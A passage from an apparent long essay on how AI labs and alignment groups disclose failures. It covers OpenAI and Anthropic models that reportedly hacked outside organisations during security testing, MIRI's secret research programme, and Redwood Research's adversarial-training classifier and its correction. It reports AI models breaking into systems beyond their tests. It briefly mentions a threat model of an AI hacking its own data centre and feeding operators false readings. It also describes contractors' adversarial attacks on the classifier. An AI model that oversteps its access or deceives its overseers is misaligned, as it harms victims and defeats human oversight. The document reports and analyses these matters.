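OpenAI had little choice but to disclose that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, because Hugging Face had already made the breach public. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that the company had detected an intrusion by an autonomous AI system. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had also told the police, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days after the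 disclosure.

OpenAI says that its security team discovered the activity internally, and the timeline in Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* is consistent with that. OpenAI had started investigating its side of the incident by 19 July. The next day it contacted Hugging Face about credentials it had found, and only then realised that the two companies were looking at the same attack. By then Hugging Face knew enough that keeping the incident secret was almost impossible.

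Anthropic had more choice about whether to disclose. It reviewed its own past cybersecurity tests because of OpenAI's disclosure. It checked more than 141,000 test runs and found three incidents, which it reported on 30 July (Chan, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, 2026). Two of the three affected organisations had not noticed (Chan, *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, 2026).

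| Failure | Who discovered it | Who was affected | Could the company have stayed silent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's incident | Hugging Face and OpenAI, separately | Hugging Face | Hardly, since the victim had gone public and told the police |
| Anthropic's incidents | Anthropic, in its own records | Three organisations | Probably, about the two that had not noticed |
| A stalled safety project | The team | Nobody outside, directly | Yes |

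AI companies sometimes disclose failures that outsiders haven't seen. Anthropic did so with at least two incidents, and DeepMind reported negative results when nobody outside had noticed the team's failure. Outside attention also isn't enough to produce an account of failed research. Reporters wrote at length about the collapse of OpenAI's Superalignment team, but they had seen only the resignations, not the experiments.

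Anthropic may have had other reasons to disclose what happened. The affected organisations would want to know that someone had been inside their systems, and once Anthropic told them, it could no longer control whether the news became public. OpenAI's disclosure had also raised the question of whether other companies running similar tests had found similar problems. By Grossman and Milgrom's argument, people who know that a company has records to check can treat its silence as bad news. Anthropic could also present its review as diligence, and it encouraged other developers to conduct similar reviews. A team with a stalled research project usually faces none of this pressure, because no outsider has been harmed or knows there is a result to ask about.

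Anthropic could describe what had gone wrong and what it was changing in the same post. But a post-mortem of a failed alignment programme may have to end by admitting that nobody yet knows how to solve the problem, while the company keeps building the models that make it urgent. A company might not want to publish that even if it had no secrets to protect.

Outside observers could make such failures harder to overlook. Anthropic has agreed to give staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, "employee-like access" to its offices and internal tools, though it told employees not to share some kinds of information, including model architectures. People working in the building would probably hear when a safety project had stopped, but they might find it harder to publish what they heard. OpenAI ran a pilot with researchers from METR and Redwood, and METR said the company had redacted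 some of the findings METR could share. Companies could let observers publish at least the aim and outcome of every safety project that closes, which would seldom require revealing a model's design.

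## Information hazards and MIRI's failed research programme

Companies keep model designs secret because rivals could profit from them. Researchers may also withhold an idea because anyone who used it could do harm. This is the only one of the usual explanations for missing post-mortems in which researchers have a duty to stay silent.

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The danger can lie in specific data, such as the genome of a lethal virus, or in a general idea, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb. Sometimes showing that something is possible is enough to help others do it. Drawing attention to published facts can also make them more dangerous, because someone looking for ways to do harm would otherwise have to search a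 vast number of possibilities.

Bostrom's definition is broad enough to cover a relative who gives away a football score. It also covers "embarrassment hazard", the damage to a reputation when an awkward truth comes out, so a researcher who protects their job by hiding a failure is also avoiding an information hazard. People in alignment usually use the term more narrowly, to mean the risk that a finding could help someone build more capable AI before anyone knows how to align it.

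Alignment researchers study how capable AI systems work, so what they learn may also help make such systems more capable. They can't reliably tell in advance which findings will do so, and they can't take a finding back once it is public. The argument for silence is that they should therefore withhold their results by default and release only those they have good reason to think safe.

MIRI (2018) illustrated the second step with two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound to show how large the error can be. It doesn't make any calculation faster, so an alignment insight of that kind would be safe to publish. Probability theory can't sort photographs of cats by itself, and a programmer can build an image classifier while hardly thinking about probability. Yet the theory was central to the discovery of machine learning,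 a use its inventors could not have foreseen.

The last step is the weakest, because nearly all the findings may be harmless even if researchers can't tell which ones are dangerous. Bostrom wrote that in many cases "the best response is no response", because the benefits of information can far outweigh its harms. He also thought outsiders often have reason to be sceptical when insiders insist on secrecy. An alignment team whose work has stalled might find it more comfortable to believe the work is dangerous than to believe it is useless.

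### MIRI's 2018 policy

In November 2018 MIRI announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". It would keep results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

Danger was only part of MIRI's reasoning for the policy. Two of its five short reasons mention the fear of helping capabilities research, and both also concern its own researchers' productivity. MIRI reported that many of its researchers shied away from ideas whose implications they had not yet checked. They said they could think more freely in closed rooms and retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. The policy let a researcher tell a colleague about an idea at once and consider its danger only when somebody wanted to publish it. A comment under *What I'll be doing at MIRI* similarly describes the aim as relieving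 researchers of pressure to decide too early, without overruling those who had concluded that they should publish.

MIRI also had reasons unrelated to danger. It was in a hurry, and explaining half-formed ideas to a wide audience takes time. It also thought outsiders would get little from those ideas. It considered its work to be at the stage electromagnetism had reached when Michael Faraday recorded his intuitions in hundreds of pages of notes, before James Clerk Maxwell condensed them into a few equations. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, added that he kept meeting people who had read its papers and badly misunderstood why MIRI had written them.

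MIRI was frank about the drawbacks of withholding results. It expected more trouble recruiting, raising money and getting useful criticism, and it knew that outside researchers would lose insights they could have used. It also acknowledged that the longer it held a result back, the more likely someone else was to waste time rediscovering it. The trouble with raising money soon appeared. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) relays complaints from donors that they lacked the data to compare MIRI with other places they could give.

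Some readers discussed the policy in the comments on *On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018), a post linking to the announcement. One thought secrecy by default was a very bad way to build a research field but made sense for a group that wanted only to make progress itself. Another recognised the problem from biosecurity, where people avoid discussing how to prevent certain attacks in case they give someone the idea. A third, who was planning a dissertation on AI systems with limited goals, said it would be frustrating to duplicate insights that MIRI already had, but still thought the policy might be beneficial.

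Under this policy, a failure stayed private unless somebody made a case for releasing it, even if nobody had judged it dangerous. The people best placed to make that case had new work to do. When MIRI publishes no post-mortem, outsiders therefore can't tell whether someone weighed the hazard and decided against publishing or whether nobody raised the question.

### Whether failures are dangerous

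A team can fail at alignment and still discover something that makes AI more capable. For example, a team might try to invent a training method that produces systems people can understand, and end up with one that produces powerful systems nobody can understand. A developer who doesn't care about understanding its systems might still want that method. How much a full technical account would help such a developer depends on how the programme failed.

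| How it failed | What a capabilities developer could learn | What alignment researchers could learn |
|---|---|---|
| The method never worked | One dead end to avoid | The same dead end |
| The method worked but its products stayed opaque | Possibly a new way to train AI | That this route does not lead to transparency |
| The work was promising but too slow | A head start, useful to a company with more staff | The same head start |
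| The team never reached a fair test | Very little | That the question is still open |

The researchers may also hope to revive the work. In that case its ideas are as sensitive as before, and "failed" means only that the researchers now spend their time on something else.

Most failures probably fall in the first or last row, though, where the hazard is small. Companies already have training methods that work, so they have little use for a list of failed approaches. The list is most useful to people who share the failed team's goal and might try the same thing. The team also knew its idea best. If it spent three years on the idea and failed, a stranger reading the report is less likely to succeed in three months, unless the stranger has far more money and staff.

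Repeating failed research can sometimes be useful. Another reader of MIRI's announcement relayed an account of NASA having three teams write the same software independently, because they are unlikely to make the same mistake. By that reasoning, a second team that knew nothing of the first might avoid its mistakes and succeed. But if both teams fail, neither can learn from comparing their attempts unless at least one knows what the other did.

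### A redacted post-mortem

Authors who fear that their technical work is hazardous can still publish the rest. A redacted post-mortem would say how much effort the team spent, what type of failure it met and which warning signs it missed, and would leave out how the method worked. An invented example could be as short as this:

> Our team of eight spent three years on a new way of training AI systems. We expected a working demonstration after one year and had none after three. Each time we got stuck, we redefined the problem and mistook that for progress. We never asked anyone outside the team whether the plan made sense.

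A funder could learn from this when to ask questions, and a new team could learn to set a date for its first demonstration, without either knowing what the method was. The authors would still have to choose their words carefully. If they added that the method had trained a capable but unreadable system, every developer would learn that such a method exists. Bostrom's point about nuclear weapons is that this can be the most useful thing to know.

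The redacted version has two weaknesses. Readers can't check the diagnosis, and a team that has the same idea can't recognise it as the one that failed. One or two outside researchers could reduce the first problem by reading the full account in confidence and publishing their opinion of it. To address the second, the redacted version could name the general area and invite anyone working on it to get in touch. In 2018 MIRI made a similar offer to researchers who shared its interests, although it had collaborators in mind rather than people about to repeat its mistakes.

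Some rough numbers help to show when redaction is worthwhile. Suppose the alignment field has 100 teams, and that hastening the arrival of dangerous AI by one month would cost each team a month of research. If a full technical account has a 1% chance of doing that, its expected cost is

0.01 × 100 = 1 team-month.

In the earlier example, where twenty other teams might run into the same dead end, a full write-up saved six team-months. On those figures the authors should publish in full unless they put the chance of harm above 6%. But few people work on anything as unusual as MIRI's programme. With only two other teams at risk, the saving falls to

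2 × 0.10 × 3 = 0.6 team-months,

and a 0.6% chance of harm is enough to cancel it. Nobody can estimate a chance that small with much confidence. A redacted account that saved half as much, with hardly any hazard, would be worth about nine days of somebody's time.

This calculation understates the hazard if faster AI progress does more damage than the loss of research time. It also leaves out what funders and students would learn from either version. Including both considerations would strengthen the case for the redacted version, which carries hardly any of the hazard and would keep most of what funders and students need.

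### The programme begun in 2017

MIRI published its first research agenda in 2014, on the mathematics of how an ideal agent would reason. Around 2015 one of its researchers, Benya Fallenstein, began working in a different direction, and by 2017 MIRI had built a new programme on ideas from Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares.

Developers train modern AI with gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers inside a neural network a little at a time to reduce its errors. These networks are hard to understand. MIRI wanted an equally general alternative that people could understand and align from the start, without trying to match existing methods for speed or convenience. It also aimed to find parts of thinking that software could carry out transparently, and to run experiments on deeper alignment problems than any previously studied on a computer. Its programmers wrote much of the code in Haskell,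 a language that suits people who like to reason about programs mathematically.

MIRI's underlying aim was what it called "deconfusion", which meant becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. It hoped to clear up enough confusion about alignment to pass the understanding on before anyone built AI as capable as people. The announcement gave no date or test for judging whether this was happening. MIRI conceded that, for the time being, its case that it was becoming less confused depended mostly on abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. Even so, Soares wrote that nobody involved expected the research to die soon.

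MIRI had a plausible reason to keep the programme secret, because a general replacement for gradient descent, if it worked, could interest people who wanted more capable AI. But MIRI guessed that most outsiders would consider the work of only academic interest.

Thirteen months later, in December 2019, MIRI (2019) was raising $1 million. It expected its research team to reach 20 people in February and planned to add about ten more by the end of 2021. Soares reported that progress had been slower than expected but steady, and that he felt less confused each week. He gave the example of noticing that order theory, a branch of mathematics about how things rank or precede one another, was the right tool for three problems that had looked unrelated. He was disappointed not to have more exciting results by then, but expected some "reasonably soon".

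It was unusually frank for a fundraising appeal. Soares also warned, correctly, that years can pass between sizeable results in this kind of research. But a growing sense of clarity is hard to distinguish from getting used to one's own assumptions, most of all for the people who have it. The engineering goal offered a better measure of progress than his impressions. Soares could have said what the software was supposed to do by then and whether it did, even if only with a yes or no.

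### "Largely failed"

In December 2020 MIRI published Soares's statement that the project had "largely failed". He explained that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. They lost hope partly because they were moving too slowly, given how soon they thought advanced AI might arrive. He didn't know whether they had carried out the project badly, the domain was too hard, or the underlying theory was flawed.

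The project did not stop completely. Some of its staff left MIRI, some moved to other experiments, and some tried to rescue the project. Many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory.

MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) put the news more gently than the full update it linked to. It said that MIRI had made less concrete progress than it expected, was scaling the work back and would look for new approaches. Subscribers who didn't read the full update would have taken this as an announcement of a change in direction.

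The full update has a mixed record on the five tests of candour. MIRI had stated the original aim in public two years earlier and repeated it. Soares stated the outcome plainly, but he defined it by how much hope he had left and did not say how far the software got. The update describes what MIRI changed, but MIRI had not settled on a cause of the failure, so readers can't judge whether the changes address it. The update contains almost no technical detail.

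Soares was reasonable to admit he was unsure whether the theory was flawed or the team was unlucky, since a confident explanation would have been easier to write but might have been false. But he didn't say how likely he thought each explanation was, and another team would need to know that before deciding whether to try the idea again. He must have had some evidence, such as whether the programs ran but didn't do what the theory predicted, or never ran at all.

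The update also doesn't revisit a forecast that MIRI could have checked without revealing anything technical. In 2018 MIRI predicted that secrecy would, on the whole, speed up its research significantly. Two years later it gave slow progress as one reason for abandoning its main programme. Secrecy may still have helped, since the work might have gone even more slowly in the open, or it may have hurt by cutting the team off from people who could have spotted a mistake. Almost no other organisation had tried working this way, so MIRI's opinion of the results would have helped other groups decide how much to hide.

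There are good reasons to read the update generously. MIRI's executive director, who had helped to invent the programme, used the word "failed" and put poor execution by his own team first on the list of possible causes. He could have described the change as a natural next step, because outsiders didn't know enough about the programme to notice that it had failed. MIRI had also already raised the year's money. Few other organisations in the field have been as candid about their main line of work.

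The less generous reading is that the admission taught other researchers very little. They learned that a talented and well-funded group had tried something for three years and given up, but they didn't learn enough detail to avoid repeating the work or to improve on it. One critic later complained on a public forum that for some areas of research nobody really knew what MIRI had attempted or how it had turned out. The critic acknowledged that MIRI's people had written about their broader strategic mistakes, but those lessons were of limited use without the research behind them. The critic also suspected that people were holding back unusual ideas because they assumed MIRI had already tried them in secret and failed. If so, the secrecy discouraged people from trying some ideas that nobody had tested, as well as failing to stop them from repeating work that MIRI had already done.

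Both readings are accurate, because they answer different questions. MIRI was willing to admit failure, which suggests that protecting its reputation wasn't the main reason for what it left out. In 2020 it also still hoped to rescue the project, which gave it a respectable reason to withhold the technical content. But that doesn't explain why it left out how many people were involved, which milestones they missed or which signs they ignored.

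### After 2020

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, writing up its general views on AI risk and supporting its older programmes on a smaller scale, including the one begun in 2017. In 2023 it changed strategy. MIRI (2024) explained that it now thought alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. It would therefore put policy and public communication ahead of research and seek an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than people. One staff member dissented in a footnote, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best in the longer run.

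The 2024 update quotes Soares's admission and dates the "engineering-heavy" programme to 2017–2020, but doesn't add a cause for the failure. Those dates don't fit well with the 2020 and 2021 push that an employee mentioned during the 2025 fundraiser, which may have been a different project. At the end of 2024, another update from MIRI (2024) reported that the organisation was setting up several new teams for its new strategy and had just over two years of reserves. By then MIRI was mainly an advocacy organisation, though it still had a research programme.

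By MIRI's own reasoning, its old results had probably become less hazardous by this time. In 2018 it wrote that the danger of helping capabilities research mattered less if advanced AI was close, because developers would get there with existing methods before new theoretical ideas could make much difference. In the autumn of 2023 it asked most of its researchers how long AI would take to reach roughly human-level generality, and the median answer was nine years. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had surprised some of the researchers, were both trained by gradient descent. A replacement for gradient descent that had not worked by 2020 was unlikely to overtake them.

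MIRI could reply that its new policy goal is a reason not to publish. A halt on large training runs would give people more time to look for other routes to powerful AI, and an abandoned alternative to gradient descent might be one of them. This concern is reasonable if the method showed any sign of working, but it does not justify withholding an account of how the team spent its three years. A better reason is that MIRI's staff believe time is short and would rather spend it persuading governments.

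### A former researcher's account

MIRI's researchers have since shown how much one can disclose about a failed project without describing its technical ideas. Thomas Kwa worked at MIRI from September 2022 to September 2023 on the sharp left turn team, a later and smaller project and the only one in the earlier tally with a known post-mortem. *Thomas Kwa’s MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) is a written conversation in which he describes that year to two members of the LessWrong forum.

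The project began with three researchers and grew to six. They first wanted to explain how an AI system's abilities might suddenly outpace its alignment, and later sought more basic insights into how an ideal goal-directed system would think. Soares advised them for about four hours a day, one week in six. They usually took up a problem, found it intractable or irrelevant, and dropped it after days or months.

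Kwa was underwhelmed by what the team produced. He blamed a shortage of concrete problems, which left the team unable to tell whether it was making progress, and an unclear idea of how the work would help anyone. He traced both to the team's inexperience, Soares's unusual research methods and the difficulty of communicating with him. Kwa did not hold much of a grudge, and thought Soares had acted rationally given his views. Soares added his own perspective to the same page. Kwa said he would next look for projects in interpretability and AI control that gave quicker feedback.

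This account does well on all five tests. It is one person's view, but it names the people and dates the turning points, so others who were there can dispute it. A reader could use it to decide whether to join a similar project. Almost none of it would help anyone build a more capable AI.

The account also suggests that secrecy contributed to the failure. Soares kept most of his detailed ideas from the team because he thought they were too close to capabilities insights, and he considered the team's chance of success too low to justify the risk. The researchers needed his approval to pass on what he did share. Because the whole purpose of the project was for them to absorb his way of thinking, they often couldn't tell which ideas were theirs to discuss. Sharing anything meant a long conversation about where each part had come from, so they were reluctant to try. When they finally talked to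 Buck Shlegeris, a former MIRI researcher, he pointed out enough problems that Kwa said he would have left earlier if he had heard them sooner.

None of this shows that secrecy damaged the programme of 2017 to 2020, which had a larger staff and different work, but there are hints of a similar problem. One of Kwa's interlocutors compared MIRI to the Manhattan Project, in which managers divided up the work so that few people understood the whole, and said that past MIRI employees had complained of something like this. Kwa had heard similar complaints. The complaints are second-hand and undated, and the employees may have been talking about another project. If they meant the 2017 programme, their complaints would support the first of Soares's three explanations, that MIRI carried out the work badly.

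Kwa reasoned that because the team was stuck, its ideas were probably not very dangerous, and after a year without impressive results he was less worried about sharing most of them. He suggested that a project like his should work in the open until it begins to produce impressive results and only then go private, which reverses MIRI's default. The obvious objection is that by the time a result looks impressive, others may be able to reproduce it from the published groundwork, although Kwa doubted that a breakthrough would come all at once. Under his rule, a project that never produced impressive results would have nothing to declassify when it ended, and its team could write the post-mortem without asking permission.

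## Redwood Research's correction of its own claims

MIRI had published so little about its programme that it had no results to take back when the work failed, whereas Redwood Research had some. In May 2022 the nonprofit, then about a year old, published a paper and a blog post on its first large project. In September it told readers that the post's tone had been too positive and explained how far the project had fallen short.

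### A filter for fictional injuries

Paul Christiano proposed the project. An AI system that behaves well almost all the time could still do irreparable harm by failing once, and ordinary training might never reveal the failure. Redwood wanted to practise removing rare failures from a system, using physical injury to a character in a story as a harmless stand-in for catastrophe.

The system in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) combined two language models, both tiny by 2026 standards. The first took three sentences of fan fiction and generated a fourth. The second, a classifier, estimated the probability that someone was injured in the new sentence. Anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut counted as an injury. If the estimate was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and generated another.

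The team then tried to strengthen the classifier by adversarial training, which means finding inputs that a model misclassifies and training the model on them. Contractors first wrote passages that described injuries but that the classifier labeled safe. GPT-3 produced more by paraphrasing them. The contractors then got a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. In one passage that the original classifier missed, a character insists he is fine, is told to look at his hand, and is then told that it is the only one he has.

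The team wanted a system that, as far as they could tell, never described an injury. Daniel Ziegler, who led the project, told the podcaster Daniel Filan that they hoped for a generator that would never fail "no matter what inputs it's given" (Filan, in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*).

### What Redwood first claimed

The blog post reported two main results. The first was that the filter worked very well on ordinary stories. About 2.5% of unfiltered sentences contained an injury, compared with an estimated 0.003% after filtering, and readers liked the filtered sentences about as much as the unfiltered ones. The second was that adversarial training made the classifier harder to fool. Contractors using the tool needed 13 minutes to find a passage that fooled the original classifier and 26 minutes to find one that fooled the final version. Redwood described the work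 as progress toward techniques that might make deceptive AI systems substantially less likely.

The original classifier had already achieved the first result without adversarial training, because the team set the threshold so low that the filter rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. Adversarial training lowered the estimated failure rate only from 0.003% to 0.002%, well within the margin of error. Redwood disclosed this, but under a heading about how adversarial training had not hurt performance.

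The test could hardly have shown an improvement anyway. Ziegler and colleagues had people label 100,033 passages, and the original and final classifiers each missed two of the 2,447 that contained an injury. Even if adversarial training had removed every failure, finding no misses would have been weak evidence, because a classifier that still missed two on average would miss none about one time in seven. At two misses per 100,000 passages, the team would have needed a million labelled passages to expect even 20 misses. Redwood put the cost of labelling 30,000 at about $10,000, so a million would have cost roughly $330,000.

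### The September follow-up

In the follow-up, Redwood wrote that the team "fell well short" of its original aim. Adversarial training had not reduced the rate of random failures, and flagrant failures remained. Redwood also reported new experiments.

| Question | First post | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Did adversarial training reduce random failures? | It "didn't hurt" | No |
| How much did the tool help attackers? | About 1,000 times cheaper than random sampling | About twice as fast as working without it |
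| How hard was the final classifier to fool? | 26 minutes per example, up from 13 | One flagrant failure took about 40 minutes |
| What did the project achieve? | Progress toward reducing a major risk | Much less alignment progress than hoped |

In the flagrant failure, a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the sentence then drifts to patrol vehicles and secret movements. The classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10%, low enough to pass the filter. A team member had built the passage with the rewriting tool, writing parts of it by hand. One reader found that GPT-3 could spot the injury if it worked through the passage step by step. Redwood replied that this was unsurprising, since the attack had targeted a different model. A fair comparison would require attacking GPT-3 with the same tool.

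Another experiment suggested that the classifier had learned little from the examples meant to teach it. Redwood tested it on rewritten passages that it had held back from training, and asked whether it thought an injury more likely than not. It judged more than 99% of them harmless, although contractors had labelled 79% of the rewrites in the training set injurious. (The paper's own table gives 62%. The higher figure may include passages that contractors marked "unsure", which the team treated as injurious in training.)

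This result is less damning than it looks, because the filter in use rejected any text that the classifier gave more than about a 0.2% chance of involving an injury. At that threshold, the final classifier blocked most of the attacks designed for earlier versions. But the result does suggest that the filter worked by rejecting anything slightly odd, and that the classifier had not learned to recognise disguised injuries. Redwood thought its models were too small to learn much from about 6,000 such examples.

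### Why the team thought it had failed

Redwood labelled its explanation "informed speculation" and offered three main causes. The contractors had mostly produced borderline cases, such as a hint that somebody's throat had been cut the day before. Redwood blamed its own instructions, which had asked for passages that contained an injury but scored as low as possible, so the contractors wrote ones that barely qualified. Training a classifier on ambiguous injuries would not necessarily make it better at catching obvious ones.

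The team had also updated the classifier only once while contractors were attacking it with the tool. The contractors found a few tricks that worked and kept using them. Redwood suspected that the classifier had learned to recognise the style of these attacks, which would make it look more robust in tests that used the same kind of attack. More frequent updates would have forced the contractors to find new tricks.

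The third cause was the choice of task. A small model can miss an injury because it doesn't understand the sentence, even if it is "trying its best". Redwood was worried instead about catastrophes that only a very capable AI system could cause, and would cause deliberately, for example by hacking its own data centre and feeding the operators false readings. A bigger classifier would have improved the results but taught the team little about such a system. Redwood thought it should have counted only vividly described injuries and trained the story generator itself to avoid them, so that a model too weak to describe an injury would almost never fail.

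Redwood said it had not shown that adversarial training doesn't work, because its own poor choices could explain the outcome. It concluded only that nobody should expect to make a system robust in a hard setting while making lots of mistakes. Many teams never write up inconclusive failures like this one.

### What prompted the correction

A reader commenting on the first post had identified the main weakness. They had hoped for a method that made failures many orders of magnitude harder to find, and thought that doubling the time needed to find one left the difficulty mostly unchanged. One of the researchers replied that he had also hoped for more, but still thought the classifier was quite robust. He guessed that finding a clear failure without the tool would take at least several hours, and invited people to try. He also guessed that the tool made attacks about ten times faster.

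Another reader objected to the claim that the tool reduced the effort of finding failures by a factor of 1,000. Redwood had compared random sampling with contractors who used the tool to try to fool the classifier. The fair comparison was between contractors with and without the tool. Redwood later ran that experiment and acknowledged the objection. Contractors took 20 minutes to find a failure in the original classifier without the tool and 13 minutes with it. For the final classifier, they took 44 minutes without it and 26 with it. The tool therefore made them about 1.5 to 1.7 times faster, which Redwood rounded up to twice as fast.

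By August 2022, Ziegler was already saying publicly that the results were disappointing. He told Filan in an interview that the team had hoped for much higher reliability and that adversarial training had not measurably improved it on ordinary stories. He also described the problems with the definition of injury that the follow-up would describe a month later. He admitted that the team had mistakenly sorted the stories alphabetically before taking a sample, so its generator had learned mostly from Alex Rider fan fiction.

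Outside criticism therefore explains only part of the correction. Anyone who read the first post closely could see that the gains were small, so Redwood could not have hidden that by staying silent. But no outsider had asked about the 99% result or produced the exploding-eyes example. Redwood looked for evidence against its own classifier after publishing the paper, and had little to gain by reporting what it found except a reputation for honesty.

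### How far the correction travelled

Redwood put a notice at the top of the original post saying that the post's tone had been too positive and linking to the follow-up, so anyone who found the old claims would also find the correction. Most of the psychologists in the Loss-of-Confidence survey had not done the same for their own papers.

The team also revised the paper. The version dated November 2022 has a more modest abstract, which leaves out the large fall in the failure rate from filtering and gives the attack times with and without the tool. Ziegler and colleagues also wrote in the introduction that adversarial training had not eliminated failures, and reported that members of their own team had found more flagrant ones than the contractors had. But the main text doesn't mention the 99% result or the regret over a "misleading impression". The paper appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning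 conference, so many researchers outside the alignment community probably read a careful account of a modest success, while readers of an alignment forum read an account of a failure.

### The five tests

The follow-up meets all five tests of candour in a few pages. It gives the aim, the outcome, the likely causes and the team's next step, which was to move to simpler tasks where a computer could check for failures. When a reader asked why Redwood was stopping if it knew what to fix, the team replied that the fixes would require starting almost from scratch and that it could learn faster on toy problems. Outsiders could check the technical claims because Redwood had released its data and the trained classifier.

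Redwood explained much less about how it came to overstate its results. It apologised for the tone of the first post but did not say who had pushed for it, whether anyone on the team had objected, or what it would change in future announcements. A young organisation presenting its first big project to funders and recruits has reasons to be upbeat, and so do researchers who have spent months on the work. Other teams face the same temptation, so an account of how it influenced Redwood might have been more widely useful than advice on training classifiers. The follow-up also omits how much money and staff time the project took, which a funder would want to know before paying for a second attempt.

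### Praise, and a critique

Readers welcomed the correction. One later reviewer thought the project had been reasonable and praised Redwood for not always trying to present its research in a positive light. Another said the correction made them hopeful that people in the field could overstate something, say "oops" and move on. They also believed that Redwood had made no similar errors since. Both wrote on a forum whose members value such admissions, so people who hire or fund researchers may not react the same way.

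In March 2023 an anonymous group calling itself Omega published a long critique of Redwood. Omega put Redwood's funding at about $21 million, a third of it for an office that Redwood ran for other organisations. It reported that around ten people had left, that the research staff had shrunk from a peak of 15 to 10, and that several people had lost their jobs in each of at least two changes of direction. Omega judged the research underwhelming for the money and blamed a shortage of senior machine-learning researchers.

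Omega quoted Redwood's admission that it had fallen well short, and called the failure "wholly unsurprising". Hundreds of researchers had spent almost a decade trying to make image classifiers robust, yet the best classifiers still got fewer than half their answers right on a standard test when an attacker made barely visible changes to the pictures. Redwood's problem was harder because attackers could write anything they liked. The critics thought a more thorough reading of the literature could have saved considerable time and money.

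The comparison with images is imperfect. An image classifier has to name the object in the picture, whereas Redwood's filter could reject any sentence that looked doubtful and have another generated, which might have made the problem much easier. One Redwood researcher added that he had fooled a comparable text classifier from Meta by hand in about ten minutes, but had needed the special tool to fool Redwood's. Contractors were still fooling the final classifier every 26 minutes, however, so a sceptic who predicted failure in 2021 would have been right.

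An academic who advised Redwood objected to the critics' reasoning. He argued that any ambitious project that fails can be made to look doomed in hindsight, and that people had advised him against several of his own most successful projects. He thought Redwood had picked a good problem but executed the work badly. It had pursued two ambitious goals at once by allowing unrestricted attacks and choosing a kind of failure that only people could recognise, although it cared mainly about the attacks. The critics replied that they had not meant to fault the choice of problem, and amended their text.

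Redwood's chief executive thanked the critics and said he shared many of their concerns but disagreed on important points. He agreed that Redwood was producing research too slowly, and blamed much of this on weak management and the way the organisation was set up. He also said the money for the shared office should not count against Redwood's research.

Other people objected to the critique itself. In *Against anonymous hit pieces*, a forum user argued that anonymous accusations are easy to abuse and asked the critics to disclose their funding and conflicts of interest. *Omega's shortform*, the critics' own page, quotes a reader who strongly disagreed with their critique of Redwood but still wanted more people to examine organisations in the field this way.

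### Did candour cost Redwood anything?

Candour can hurt an organisation by giving its critics more to quote. Omega's critique of the injury project rested partly on an admission that Redwood had volunteered. But the critics already doubted the project would succeed for unrelated reasons, and they gave Redwood credit for having learned from the project.

The funding record is also inconclusive. Longterm Wiki's *Redwood Research*, a thinly sourced reference page, lists grants from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) of $9.4 million in 2021, $10.7 million in 2022 and $5.3 million in 2023. If those figures are right, Redwood's support from its main funder halved in the year after the correction. But by then Redwood also had fewer researchers and was changing direction. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed two months after the correction, and Redwood never received the $6.6 million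 that FTX's charitable fund had promised. Coefficient later gave Redwood much more, mostly on the basis of newer work.

Open Philanthropy, Redwood's main funder, probably learned little from the correction. One of its chief executives sat on Redwood's board, and many of its staff worked in an office that Redwood ran. Redwood also thanked Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, for detailed comments on the follow-up. Publishing the correction therefore put little of Redwood's funding at risk.

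It is hard to tell from Redwood's case alone how much candour harmed it, because nobody knows what would have happened had it left the first post alone. Redwood also chose to be candid, and may have done so because it felt secure. But it did survive admitting that its first big project failed, which rules out the strongest version of the fear, that no young organisation can.

### After the injury project

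Redwood spent several more months on adversarial training with simpler tasks. The adviser recalled that the team stopped because progress was slower than it wanted. He thought it should have been able to make that decision after one or two months. For a few weeks, the team had been stuck on what turned out to be a standard problem, which it didn't recognise because it didn't know the literature well enough. Redwood seemed to him to take related research much more seriously afterwards.

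This is a useful account of why the second attempt failed, and it partly supports the critics who had recommended more reading. But the adviser gave it in a reply to a comment on someone else's critique. A researcher who read only the September follow-up would learn that Redwood was still excited about adversarial training and was trying it on simpler tasks, but not that the results on those tasks were also disappointing.

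Redwood had meanwhile put much of its effort into interpretability, the attempt to work out how neural networks produce their answers. It developed causal scrubbing, a method for testing explanations of how a network works. Researchers replace the parts of the network's internal activity that should not matter if the explanation is right, then check whether the network still behaves the same way. Redwood also brought in 30 to 50 junior people for a short programme to apply its methods. By March 2023, according to Omega, it was moving away from this work and did not plan to continue it for more than another six months. The critics had heard that many of the junior researchers' projects failed for lack of guidance.

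Redwood told the critics that it considered causal scrubbing more significant than the interpretability paper they had singled out for praise. Its chief executive's reply dealt with management and the pace of research, which might explain why the programme produced less than he wanted. Another interpretability team could not learn from the reply whether the methods had reached a limit or Redwood had found something it preferred to work on.

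The critics also understood that Redwood had never written up a significant fraction of its research. They estimated that writing up a project takes 10–20% as long as the project itself, and thought most projects were worth that time. They believed Redwood was reluctant because much of the work was meant only to guide its own next steps, and because some of its leaders worried that publishing weak papers would do harm. A team with high standards for what it publishes can therefore leave less of a record of its failures than a careless one. Redwood had to correct its public claims about the injury project, but it had no such obligation for work it had never announced.

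## Interpretability teams and the negative results on sparse autoencoders

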